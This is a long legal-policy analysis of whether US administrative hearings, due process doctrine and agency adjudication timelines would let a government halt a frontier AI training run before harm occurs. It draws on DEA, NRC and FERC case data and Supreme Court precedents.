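# Administrative hearings and frontier AI training runs: could a hearing finish before the harm?

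## What a hearing before a halt involves, and which timelines are compared

In the United States, a federal agency often has to give a company a hearing before ordering it to stop doing something. The fullest kind of hearing is formal adjudication, a trial-like proceeding that the agency decides on a record of evidence, with a right of appeal. An administrative law judge, an agency official with some legal independence from the agency, usually presides. Contested cases often last a year or more. Developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, can train and release a model in less time. A training run, the continuous computation that produces the model, lasts weeks or months, and release can follow soon afterwards. If a government may issue a halt order (a binding order to stop or restrict the training, internal use or release of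 a model) only after a full hearing, the order may come too late to prevent any harm.

Suppose a developer plans a 90-day training run. On day 45, an agency receives test results from a partly trained version that suggest the finished model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The agency proposes a halt order, but the developer disputes the tests and asks for a hearing. Unless a rule requires the developer to pause training, the run continues through its remaining 45 days while the lawyers prepare.

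An agency in that position would first need the power to act. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, concluded that a full system for licensing the creation and spread of such models would almost certainly require new legislation. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise found no agency with authority to restrict frontier models in general. If Congress granted that power, it could adopt, shorten or replace the existing procedure described below.

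### The steps of a formal adjudication

The governing statute is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and the relevant parts are sections 554 and 556 to 558 of title 5 of the US Code. Most agency decisions are not subject to its formal rules. Harrington and Sheffner (2021) explain in *Informal Administrative Adjudication* that those rules apply when another statute calls for a hearing "on the record" or expressly invokes them. When a statute did neither, courts typically accepted an agency's reasonable view that it could use a simpler procedure. Courts may stop doing so, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must interpret statutes for themselves. A legislature that wants a quick procedure for AI would therefore be safer specifying it in the statute.

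Section 554 also has exemptions, which the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* lists in full. One covers military and foreign affairs functions, and another covers decisions that "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections". A halt order that followed automatically from a failed test might fit the second exemption, though a developer would surely argue that the decision didn't rest solely on the test, because someone had to interpret the result.

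Where the formal rules do apply, the case moves through seven steps. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which registers the doctors, pharmacies and distributors that handle controlled drugs, is a useful example because its statute requires formal adjudication and its rules set specific time periods for several of the steps.

**Notice.** The agency must tell the company when and where the hearing will take place, the legal authority for it, and the facts and points of law the agency asserts. For a licence holder, the notice is often a show-cause order, which tells the holder to explain why the agency should not suspend or revoke the licence. Under *21 U.S.C. § 824*, the DEA's order must set the appearance at least 30 days after the holder receives it. The holder may offer a corrective action plan in the meantime, which the DEA must consider.

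**Answer.** The company replies and has 30 days to request a hearing under the DEA's rule, the eCFR's *§ 1301.43 Request for hearing or appearance; waiver; default*. If it misses the deadline without good cause, it gives up the hearing and admits the facts alleged. The Drug Enforcement Administration (2022) tightened these rules and added a formal answer, so an uncontested case can now end early. A frontier developer with a costly run under way would presumably contest the case.

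During the exchange of evidence, the judge can issue subpoenas where the law allows them, order depositions and call the parties to a conference. In complex cases, according to the LSU Law Center's *Adjudication, Formal*, a prehearing conference often produces binding agreements about evidence and witnesses, and it gives the parties a last chance to settle. In the AI case, disputes over trade secrets, test methods and access to the model would probably arise at this stage.

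**Hearing.** Each side presents its case, rebuts the other's and cross-examines witnesses as far as full disclosure of the facts requires. The agency has the burden of proof because it proposes the order. Section 556, again in the National Archives text, also requires the decision to rest only on the transcript, exhibits and filings. That suits a dispute about past conduct, but a model in training changes every day, so evidence about the day-45 version may be out of date by the time the judge rules. New tests would give the other side more evidence to answer.

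Before the judge decides, the parties may submit proposed findings, and the record must show a ruling on each one. Under Section 557 in the Office of the Federal Register's *Administrative Procedure Act*, the judge's initial decision becomes the agency's own unless somebody appeals or the agency takes up the case itself. In other cases, the judge only recommends a decision and the agency makes it. The DEA follows this second procedure. Under FindLaw's *§ 21.1316.65 Report and record*, the DEA's judge must wait at least 25 days after serving the report before sending the record to the agency's head.

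On appeal, the head of the agency, or its commission, generally has the same powers as if it were deciding the case from the start. Staff who investigated or prosecuted the case may not advise on the decision, so an agency with only a handful of people who understand frontier models would have to split them between the two jobs.

The company can then challenge the decision in court. For DEA decisions, the statute allows 30 days after notice to petition a federal court of appeals. A court can sometimes pause an order while it considers the case.

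A contested DEA case has two compulsory waits, 30 days before the appearance and 25 after the judge's report. Together they exceed the 45 days left in the example, even without counting the hearing. But *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022) describes investigations, inspections and conferences as the early stages of one process, which resolve most cases before any formal hearing. A developer could end the matter by agreeing on day 46 to pause, so the harder case is one in which it refuses.

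### Applying for a licence, losing one and contesting an emergency order

When people cite the length of "a hearing", they may mean any of three proceedings, which differ in what the company may do while it waits. A company applying for a licence cannot start until the agency decides. A company facing revocation can continue until the decision. A company that has received an emergency order must stop immediately and argue its case afterwards.

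Section 558(c), in the National Archives text, requires an agency to decide licence applications "within a reasonable time". According to *Section 9--Sanctions and Powers*, a chapter of the Attorney General's 1947 manual on the Act, an early draft would have granted any application automatically unless the agency decided it or set it for hearing within 60 days. Congress dropped that limit, although under the drug law of the time an application to sell a new drug took effect on the sixtieth day unless the government acted. Under a default like this, an agency's delay lets the activity go ahead instead of holding it up.

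Applications for a first licence also follow a lighter procedure. The agency may take evidence in writing where this harms no party, and the ban on investigators advising the decision-makers does not apply. The agency can also skip the recommended decision if it finds on the record that its duties urgently require this. Mark and Scher discuss a licensing system that could control training, access through a hosted service and publication of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. If such a system had covered training, the developer in the example would have needed approval before day 1.

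Revoking a licence is harder for the agency. Before it opens proceedings, section 558(c) requires it to warn the holder in writing and allow a chance to comply, unless the holder acted wilfully or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. Even when no warning is required, the licensing statute and the Constitution determine whether a hearing must come before the revocation. According to the 1947 manual, holders of temporary permits have no right to a warning, so a legislature could loosen these constraints by issuing short training permits. It would need to take care with renewals, because a holder who applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity keeps it until the agency decides. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define exactly what entitlement a developer has and when it begins.

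Emergency orders, by contrast, take effect before the hearing. The DEA can impose an immediate suspension if it finds an "imminent danger to the public health or safety". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia (2019) described this as suspension without a prior hearing, and noted that Congress had raised the threshold in 2016. The suspension lasts until the proceedings end, including court review, unless the agency withdraws it or a court dissolves it.

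That clause covers only danger that arises from the holder's failure to control drugs properly or meet its other legal obligations. An AI law with the same limit would not cover a developer that followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule, the eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, is broader and lets the Commission act on "potentially hazardous conditions" without alleging a violation.

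The nuclear rule also gives the company two ways to challenge an order. The company has 20 days, unless the order sets another period, to answer and demand a hearing on the order as a whole. It can separately ask the presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect, arguing that the order rests on suspicion or error rather than adequate evidence. Commission staff must respond to that motion within five days. The rule allows no subpoenas or discovery for any live testimony on the motion, and the presiding officer may not suspend the order while considering it. The full hearing can come much later. In January 2006 the Commission barred David Geisen, a former nuclear plant employee, from the industry for five years with immediate effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) cites a 2009 decision in his case and a 2010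 ruling on appeal, by which time the five-year ban was nearly over.

### Where in a model's life a halt could fall

An order in the example would interrupt training. An agency could also act later, but it could undo less as the model gets closer to public release.

| Stage | What happens | What remains reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model learns from a very large body of data | Almost everything: the developer can delete the unfinished weights, or resume later from a saved copy |
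| Post-training | Further training, including reinforcement learning, shapes behaviour and skills | Much the same, though the weights are now closer to a usable product and more attractive to thieves |
| Testing | Staff and outside evaluators probe the model, sometimes giving it software tools | The developer can end the tests, but cannot undo anything the model did to outside systems |
| Internal use | Employees put the model to work inside the company, for instance on code and research | The developer can switch the model off; the code and discoveries remain, as do any later models it helped to build |
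| Hosted release | Outside users reach the model through servers that the developer or its partners control | The provider can cut off access; harm already done and outputs already saved remain |
| Publication of weights | Anyone can download the model and run it privately | Very little: the developer can take down its own copy but cannot recall the others |

The stages overlap. A developer may test saved versions throughout a run, and may give employees an early version while post-training continues. Theft can also make any earlier stage resemble the last, since a thief who copies the weights can run or publish them.

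Stopping a run is largely reversible, unlike releasing a model's weights, which nobody can recall. If the developer wins its hearing, it can usually restart from the last saved copy, having lost time, money and perhaps its lead over a competitor. Those losses can be heavy and are the main reason to let the developer speak early.

### The timing condition

A halt order prevents a given harm only if the time to detect the danger, decide and comply is shorter than the time left before the harm. In symbols:

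*D* + *H* + *C* < *L*

*D* is the time from when the danger first exists until the agency learns of it. *H* is the time from then until a halt order takes effect, and *C* is the time the developer needs to carry out the order. *L* is the time from when the danger first exists until the harm occurs. In the example, the count starts on day 45, when the agency already knows of the danger, so *D* is zero. If better tests could have revealed the danger on day 20, the agency had lost 25 days before the first filing.

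If the hearing comes before the halt, *H* covers every step until the order binds the developer. The order may become binding at the initial decision, at the end of agency review, or later still if a court pauses it. If the hearing comes after the halt, *H* is only the time the agency takes to prepare and serve an emergency order. The length of the hearing then determines how long a developer might suffer under a mistaken order, but not whether the order comes in time. A standstill is a rule or agreement that the disputed activity waits for the decision. It affects *L* instead of *H*, because harm that depends on the activity cannot occur while the developer complies, however long the hearing takes.

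*C* is easy to overlook. A developer may be able to stop a computation quickly, but tracing every copy of a model's weights, or removing a model from internal systems that depend on it, could take much longer.

Most of the difficulty is in determining *L*, because the end of training is only one possible deadline. If the concern is public misuse, the deadline is the release date, so a developer that finishes training on day 90 but releases the model on day 150 gives the agency two more months. For open weights, the deadline is when the weights are published. If the concern is internal use, the harm may begin before training ends, for example if employees start working with an early version on day 60. A model that could cause damage during its own training or testing leaves even less time. Theft has no specific date, because the risk begins as soon as there are weights worth stealing and accumulates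 for as long as the hearing continues.

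## Legal doctrine on when a hearing must come first and how late it may come

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property "without due process of law". The Fourteenth Amendment places the same duty on the states, and both amendments protect companies as well as people. By default, the government must tell an owner what it intends to do, and listen to the reply, before it takes property or a licence. Georgia, for example, used to suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident unless the driver posted security for the damage. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that the state first had to hold a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable.

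A prior hearing of this kind can be much simpler than formal adjudication. *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) concerned a security guard whose employer had dismissed him for concealing a criminal conviction. The Court required notice of the charge, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before the dismissal, and left the full hearing for later. An agency could do the same for an AI developer in a day, by sending the test results in the morning and hearing the company's engineers in the afternoon. Most of the long hearings that might outlast a training run happen because a statute requires formal adjudication, which is usually more than the Constitution requires.

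The developer must also have some property at stake. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university did not renew a lecturer's one-year contract, and the Court found that he had no right to a hearing because nothing entitled him to a second year. Mark and Scher infer that courts are unlikely to find a protected interest in a model that doesn't exist yet, although money spent on preparation could create an expectation. They suggest licences that lapse unless the holder renews them, so that nobody acquires an indefinite entitlement. For a run already under way, their view is probably too narrow. The developer owns or rents the chips and owns the code and the partly trained weights, and an order to stop using them takes away much of their value whether or not the run was licensed.

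### The test in Mathews v. Eldridge, applied to a training run

Courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure is due and when. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after concluding from medical reports that he could work again, and he argued that he was entitled to a hearing first. The Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing the added procedure.

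Eldridge lost because the medical reports were fairly reliable, he could answer them in writing, and he would receive back pay if he won later. The Court ruled this way even though it knew that hearing decisions came more than a year after the payments stopped.

In the earlier example, a developer is on day 45 of a 90-day run, and an agency believes the finished model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer would argue that its private interest is strong because idle chips cost money every day and a competitor could take its lead. Unlike Eldridge, it would not be compensated later if it won, because the government is not usually liable in damages for a mistaken regulatory order. The government would answer that only money is at stake and that the run can resume from a saved copy. It could add that the Court required a prior hearing for welfare recipients, who might otherwise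 go without food, but not for Eldridge, whose benefits did not depend on need, and that a well-funded company has a weaker claim than either.

The developer has the stronger argument on the risk of error. Doctors had long experience writing and reading the kind of report used against Eldridge. Tests for dangerous capabilities are much newer, and their results can depend on how evaluators prompt the model and which tools they give it. The agency would also be predicting what a half-trained model will be able to do 45 days later. An engineer who knows the system might find a mistake within hours, so even a short hearing could be valuable. The agency could weaken this argument by having a second team repeat the test and by inviting written comments before it acts.

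The danger in this example comes from outsiders using the finished model. The government appears to have a very strong interest in acting before a hearing, since it is trying to prevent mass deaths and a long hearing would let the run finish. But the developer could reply that an order against release would prevent the harm just as well, and that training should continue during the hearing. To stop the training itself without a hearing, the agency needs evidence of a danger that could arise before release, such as theft of the weights.

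A court would probably accept a halt of a few weeks if the developer had a quick chance to reply first. It would be less likely to let an agency stop a run for months based on disputed tests without hearing from the developer until the end.

### When the government may act before any hearing

Courts have long allowed officials to act before a hearing in emergencies. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Supreme Court found three features common to its earlier cases: an important public interest, a special need for very prompt action, and a government official who decided under a narrowly drawn statute. The cases differ in how certain the danger was and how much the owner stood to lose.

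The oldest of the leading cases is *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908). Health inspectors told a warehouse to hand over 47 barrels of poultry they considered putrid. When the company refused, the city stopped its deliveries. The company said there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep in cold storage while a court heard the matter. The Supreme Court held that the city could seize and destroy bad food before a hearing, and that the legislature could decide whether the danger justified doing so. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to prove to a jury that the food was unfit.

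The warehouse's argument resembles a developer's promise to keep a finished model unreleased until the hearing ends. A court that followed the 1908 decision would not have to accept such a promise. But it is much easier to show that a chicken is rotten than that a model is dangerous, and a mistake about 47 barrels does far less damage than a mistake about a model.

*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) extended the power beyond threats to health. The company distributed a food supplement, Nutrilite, with a booklet that federal officials considered misleading. Nobody claimed the product was harmful. The officials found probable cause and arranged eleven seizures, and the company argued that it should have had a hearing before that finding. The Court compared the finding to an indictment, which a grand jury may also issue without hearing the accused. It acknowledged that the damage to a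 business could be incalculable, but held that where only property was at stake, a hearing at some later stage was enough. Each seizure did start a court case, whereas an AI agency that issued its own halt order would not automatically face a judge.

The closest precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), because it concerned a continuing industrial activity. A federal statute required inspectors to stop a surface mine at once if a violation endangered public health or safety, or could reasonably be expected to cause significant, imminent environmental harm. The operator could ask for temporary relief and had to receive an answer within five days. The order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held an informal hearing at or near the mine. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme, holding that occasional errors by inspectors did not make the whole procedure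 unconstitutional.

Mark and Scher rely on the diseased-food case and on others that allowed tax collection and wartime seizures without a prior hearing. They reason that a court would probably let the government end a model's licence before a full hearing, since uncontrollable AI would be far more dangerous than bad food. They concede that the government would need evidence of an impending emergency, but they move too quickly from the size of the danger to the strength of the evidence for it. The inspectors in Chicago said the poultry was already putrid, while an agency halting a training run would usually be predicting harm. *Hodel*, which Mark and Scher don't discuss, would support their argument better, because the mining statute in that case covered harm that had not happened yet.

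### How soon the hearing must follow

If officials act before holding a hearing, the Constitution limits how long they may make the company wait for one. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended harness racing trainer John Barchi's licence for 15 days without a prior hearing after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him before a hearing because the test gave it reasonable grounds. But state law set no date for the later hearing and then gave the racing board up to 30 days to decide, so Barchi would probably have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. The Court held that this violated due process, and saw little or no state interest in the delay.

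Under *Barchi*, an order halting an AI training run is not automatically constitutional just because it is short. If an agency stopped a run for 30 days and scheduled the hearing for day 40, the developer could make the same complaint as the horse trainer.

The Supreme Court accepted a longer wait in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had suspended James Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the agency. The statute required a hearing within 30 days of a written request and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The Court found that even the full 90 days would not be too long, partly because the indictment came from an independent body and so gave good assurance that the suspension was not baseless. The Court also noted that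 Mallen had an interest in a decision made without "excessive haste" and that the indictment had already done most of the damage to his reputation.

A 90-day delay is not always permissible. The Court considered the harm that delay caused, the government's reason for it and the likelihood of a mistake, and each could be different for a halted training run. In the example, a decision 90 days after the halt would come on day 135, 45 days after the developer had expected to finish. There would also be no indictment, so an agency that wanted as much time as the FDIC had would do well to obtain an outside evaluator's finding before acting. That would be the closest substitute for the grand jury's independent check.

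Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act gives a licence holder the right to a warning and a chance to comply, but that right also does not apply when public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. The exception is broad because "interest" covers more than physical danger, but it does not remove any hearing the developer is owed. The exception matters only if the developer has a licence, which the Act defines to include permits, registrations and other approvals. Without the exception, the developer on day 45 could ask for time to comply, and the Act does not specify how much. If the danger comes from the model's abilities, the developer may be able to correct little without stopping the run.

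Mark and Scher ask whether the government may act before a hearing, but not how soon the hearing must follow, which is the question in *Barchi* and *Mallen*. They also rely on the Fourteenth Amendment, although a federal halt order would fall under the Fifth. This error matters little because courts apply the *Mathews* test under both. A more serious problem is that they call due process concerns negligible in their summary, but say in their analysis that a hearing after a licence is terminated is not enough unless the government's interest is very strong. The delays they measure are for rulemaking, the process of writing general regulations, and do not show how long one company's hearing would take. For example, they give 208 days for approving a new set of questions to developers, though the steps they list add up to 268 days when the budget office's review is included.

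### If releasing a model is speech

The rules become stricter if a halt order restricts expression. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without doing so, and the state convicted him even though it agreed that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the scheme. It held that a censor must go to court itself and prove that the film is unprotected. The censor may hold up the film only for a brief, specified period before the court reviews the case, and the court must then decide promptly. In one earlier Maryland case, the first court ruling took four months and the appeal took two more.

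The Court later set specific time limits for imported material. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), it read a customs law as requiring officials to go to court within 14 days of a seizure and the court to finish within another 60. If similar limits applied to AI, an agency could impose a standstill on a release, but it could not keep a model off the market during a year-long formal adjudication. The agency would also have to start the court case itself, whereas the Chicago warehouse had to sue the city.

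Whether *Freedman* applies depends on what the order stops. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. Their argument about weights relies on *Bernstein*, an encryption case, but the appeals court withdrew the 1999 opinion they cite when it agreed to rehear the case. An order to stop a training run has less to do with speech than an order against publishing weights or opening a chat service, because during training nobody is yet communicating anything to the public.

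As a precaution, Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume strong protection and build *Freedman*'s safeguards into any licensing system: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. They do not say how many days would count as prompt. They add that the safeguards are unnecessary if a court considers the rule content-neutral, as the Supreme Court held for park permits in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). A test for whether a model will write bioweapon instructions might not count as content-neutral, because evaluators must judge what the text says. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and Mark and Scher reasonably expect national security to count as one.

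A halt order aimed at one release, outside any licensing system, could face an even harder test, because courts presume that a direct ban on publication is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher's main example of a ban that survived, at least for a while, is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design. The district judge moved quickly, issuing a temporary restraining order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction on March 26, but a newspaper later published similar material and the government dropped the case. The same could happen with open weights if a single copy reached someone the order did not bind.

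### Whether the case belongs in court at all

Some disputes may have to go to a court from the start. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant is entitled to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, so the SEC could no longer impose those penalties through its own judges. The Court called the remedy "all but dispositive" because fines were traditionally a matter for courts of law, which used juries. A halt order resembles an injunction, which courts of equity issued without juries. *Jarkesy* alone therefore threatens an AI agency's power to fine developers more than its power to stop them.

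The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, went further on March 20, 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered Intuit, which makes the TurboTax software, to stop advertising products as free unless it met detailed conditions, but had not fined it. In *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, Jones (2026) wrote for the court that the case still belonged before a federal judge. The court reasoned that deceptive advertising closely resembled fraud and deceit, which courts had always handled, and that the Constitution gives courts cases in equity as well as cases at law. An order to stop a practice could therefore require a federal court even if it carried no penalty.

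Whether an AI halt would go the same way depends largely on how Congress wrote the duty it enforces. According to *Separation of Powers Leading Case*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Jarkesy* distinguished fraud from workplace safety standards that were "self-consciously novel" and had no roots in the common law. Agencies may still decide cases under such standards. Jones also listed government permits among the matters agencies have traditionally handled. A licensing law with specific test thresholds and security requirements would fit these categories fairly well.

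A law that only told developers to take reasonable care would be more open to challenge. In an earlier case about customer data, the Fifth Circuit compared a telephone company's statutory duty to negligence, an old common-law claim. A developer could also argue that stopping a dangerous activity is like stopping a public nuisance, which courts have long done by injunction. The government would reply that officials also dealt with nuisances on their own authority, as they did with the poultry in Chicago.

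*Intuit* is a narrow ruling for now, covering only deceptive advertising. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress in June that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, partly because the parties had not fully argued the difference between penalties and orders to stop. But a developer headquartered outside Texas could also benefit from it. Intuit is a Californian company, and the FTC's statute let it bring its challenge in a circuit where it did business. An AI law with a similar clause would give most large developers the same choice.

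The Supreme Court has since shown one way for agencies to keep part of the process. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court voted eight to one to uphold penalty orders from the Federal Communications Commission because they bind nobody until the government wins a fresh jury trial. An AI agency could use that design for fines, but it would not work for halting a training run, since the developer could keep training until the trial ended.

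Seeking a halt in court need not be slower than seeking one through an agency. The FTC's administrative proceeding against Intuit took about 22 months from the complaint to the Commission's decision, and the appeal ended almost four years after the complaint. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day. If the other side has had no notice, the order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can usually extend it once for the same period. A preliminary injunction can then stay in force until the case ends.

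The government must convince the judge. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Fifth Circuit Holds Deceptive Advertising Claims Must Be Adjudicated in Federal Court* (2026), the FTC asked a court for a preliminary injunction against Intuit on March 28, 2022. The judge refused, and the agency turned to its own hearing process. An AI agency that lost such a motion on day 50 would have little use for a hearing that ended a year later. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the agency halt a run for a few days on its own authority and requiring it to ask a court for any extension. *Hodel* supports the initial halt, and early court review would answer much of the concern in *Freedman* and *Intuit*. No court has yet ruled on such a scheme for AI.

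## How long ordinary agency hearings and licence proceedings have taken

The most detailed timings of formal adjudication come from the DEA's cases against doctors, pharmacies and drug distributors. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, in *The Drug Enforcement Administration's Adjudication of Registrant Actions* (2014), timed all 178 cases the DEA decided from 2008 through 2012. Cases decided in 2009 took an average of 730 days from the first order to the final decision, and by 2012 the average had fallen to 366 days. In the example of the 90-day training run, 45 days remain when the agency proposes a halt, so even the 2012 average is about eight times the time left.

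### The Drug Enforcement Administration, 2008 to 2012

The inspectors measured the time from when the DEA issued an order to when the Administrator, who heads the agency, made the final decision. The investigation beforehand and any court appeal afterwards would add to the total. The DEA had never measured this itself. None of its three tracking systems followed a case from start to finish, so the inspectors assembled the dates from published decisions, docket sheets and a spreadsheet that the Administrator's legal adviser kept.

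| Type of case | Average days, 2008 | Average days, 2012 | With the judges, 2012 | With the Administrator, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-cause order, with a judge's recommendation | 616 | 371 | 181 | 158 |
| Immediate suspension, with a judge's recommendation | 647 | 459 | 274 | 185 |
| Either kind of order, without a judge's recommendation | 303 | 281 | None | 167 |

The DEA's chief judge told the inspectors that a doctor who has received only a show-cause order can go on writing improper prescriptions until the final decision. Under an immediate suspension, a long case hurts the registrant instead. In 2006 the DEA set a goal of 180 days for these cases, mainly because a federal court had found that it denied a suspended registrant due process by not holding a timely hearing. The judge had to begin the hearing within 60 days and send a recommendation to the Administrator within 150,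 which left the Administrator 30 days to decide. Extra time the registrant asked for did not count against the judge's limit.

The judges generally met their part of the goal, averaging 105 days in the 13 suspension cases where the registrant asked for no extra time. The Administrator's office then took an average of 203 days on the suspension cases it received, longer than the goal for the entire process. It met the 30-day limit in only one of the 41 cases.

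The difficulty of the cases does not explain these delays. Thirteen of the suspensions concerned registrants who had lost their state licences, and the DEA's own precedents required it to revoke their registrations, so nobody needed to hear witnesses. The judges still took 90 days on average, and the Administrator 203, the same as for suspension cases in general. The DEA replied that the delay had no effect on these people, who could not prescribe controlled drugs without a state licence anyway. This is a fair answer about harm, but it doesn't explain why the decisions took so long.

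Cases without a judge's recommendation were also slow, averaging 281 days in 2012, even though most of these registrants had never asked for a hearing. DEA lawyers spent 58 of those days preparing the file, because they had no deadline for sending it, and the Administrator's office had it for another 167. An agency could therefore still issue a halt order long after a training run had ended if an AI law abolished the hearing but set no deadline for the decision.

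The DEA objected to the inspectors' description of its cases as "very lengthy", since they had not compared it with any other agency. It also said that some judges left poor records or made legal mistakes that the Administrator had to correct. The inspectors answered that the agency had missed its own goal. The DEA made a stronger point that it could suspend a registrant immediately if the person went on diverting drugs during the case. A slow hearing therefore doesn't have to delay a halt to the diversion.

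These figures are now 14 to 18 years old, and no comparable series has replaced them. In 2014 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) told the inspectors that it planned a rule to end uncontested cases by default, and it adopted one in November 2022. Two recent decisions, both apparently made without a hearing, give some idea of the pace since then. According to DEA's *Dawn Evert, N.P.; Decision and Order* (2025), the agency suspended a Colorado nurse practitioner on February 25, 2025, and published the final decision 247 days later. In DEA's *Hollywood Medical Rehabilitation Care, Inc.; Decision and Order* (2025), 332 days passed between the show-cause order and publication. Two cases are far too few for an average, but they don't suggest that uncontested cases have become much faster since 2012.

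### Morris & Dickson, 2018 to 2023

Most DEA registrants are doctors, nurses and pharmacies. A frontier developer is more like Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana drug distributor with annual revenue of about $4 billion, which could afford to contest every step of its case. The case took just over five years.

The DEA's *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023) records most of the dates in this case. On May 2, 2018, the agency issued a show-cause order and immediately suspended the company's two registrations. It alleged that since January 2014 the company had shipped about 12,000 unusually large orders of the painkillers oxycodone and hydrocodone but had reported only three suspicious orders. The company obtained a temporary restraining order against the suspension, and the DEA withdrew the suspension on May 18, so it was in effect for at most 16 days.

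In the main case, the judge had scheduled the hearing for November 13, 2018, but in October the company sued in federal court, arguing that the DEA's judges had not been validly appointed. The judge put the case on hold. The court dismissed the suit on December 28 for lack of jurisdiction, and the hearing took place from May 13 to 16, 2019, six months late. On August 29 the judge recommended revoking both registrations. The parties filed their objections and replies, and the file reached the Administrator's office on November 26.

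The Morris & Dickson case waited almost three and a half years for a decision from the DEA Administrator, a post held by three people in that time, according to FDA Law Blog's *Another Mystery Solved*. The DEA admitted that the delay was longer than usual but partly blamed the company. In March 2020, Morris & Dickson had asked it to postpone the decision until the COVID-19 crisis eased or the two sides settled. In January 2022, the company again asked for more time, and for permission to add new evidence of its improvements. The Administrator, Anne Milgram, signed the decision to revoke on May 19, 2023, and the agency published it on May 30, which was 1,854 days after the first order.

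Morris & Dickson kept trading during nearly all of that time. Goodman and Mustian (2023), in *Drug distributor that failed to flag suspicious opioid orders gets license revoked*, reported that the company kept shipping drugs for nearly four years after the judge's recommendation. They quoted former DEA officials as saying such decisions usually take no more than two years. The final decision gave the company another 90 days, until August 28, 2023, partly so it could negotiate.

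The company negotiated a settlement with DEA, which DEA (2024) announced in February 2024. The company admitted the wrongdoing, gave up one of its two registrations and forfeited $19 million. According to PBS's *DEA reverses decision stripping drug distributor of licenses for fueling opioid crisis* (2024), the agreement reversed the revocation and allowed the company to stay in business.

The company's later shipments may have been less dangerous than its earlier ones. It hired former DEA officials in 2018 to redesign its controls, and the judge called the new system impressive. The proceedings may well have pushed it to improve long before they ended. But the DEA could force it to stop only through the suspension, which lasted about two weeks, or revocation, which was five years away. An AI developer that obtained a similar restraining order on day 47 could finish its training run before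 anyone decided the main case.

### Energy, nuclear, financial and medicine cases

Agencies in other fields also tend to take a year or more, although what the company is allowed to do in the meantime varies a good deal.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity prices and interstate pipelines, publishes standard timetables for its hearings. The *Summary of Procedural Time Standards for Hearing Cases*, archived in 2013, allows 29.5 weeks for a simple case, 47 for a complex one and 63 for an exceptionally complex one. These periods run from the chief judge's naming of a judge to that judge's initial decision, and don't include the Commission's own review. Kreitner gave the same three periods in *Considerations When Evaluating a Request* in October 2024. FERC has much shorter timetables for some complaints.

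The timetables are targets, and cases often run past them. Kreitner found that parties commonly asked for two to six more weeks at the outset and usually met no opposition. In a current case, the Commission changed which side had the burden of proof and added a related dispute in January 2026. The parties then asked for 89 more days, according to the *Unopposed Joint Expedited Motion for Extension of Procedural Schedule* (2026) from CAISO, which runs most of California's electricity grid. New electricity rates can generally take effect during a case, subject to refunds if the company loses. Long cases are tolerable because a refund corrects an overcharge fairly well, but there is no similar remedy once a model's weights have leaked.

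In nuclear licensing, by contrast, nobody may build or run a new reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it. Delay therefore hurts the applicant, so industry and its supporters press for speed. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the NRC to complete hearings within two years of accepting an application, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). The White House's executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, told the NRC to set a limit of 18 months for a final decision on any new reactor, counted from the first required step. The order enforces its deadlines by capping the hourly fees the NRC can collect. Pillsbury (2026) compares the 18 months with a 25-month limit in the Act.

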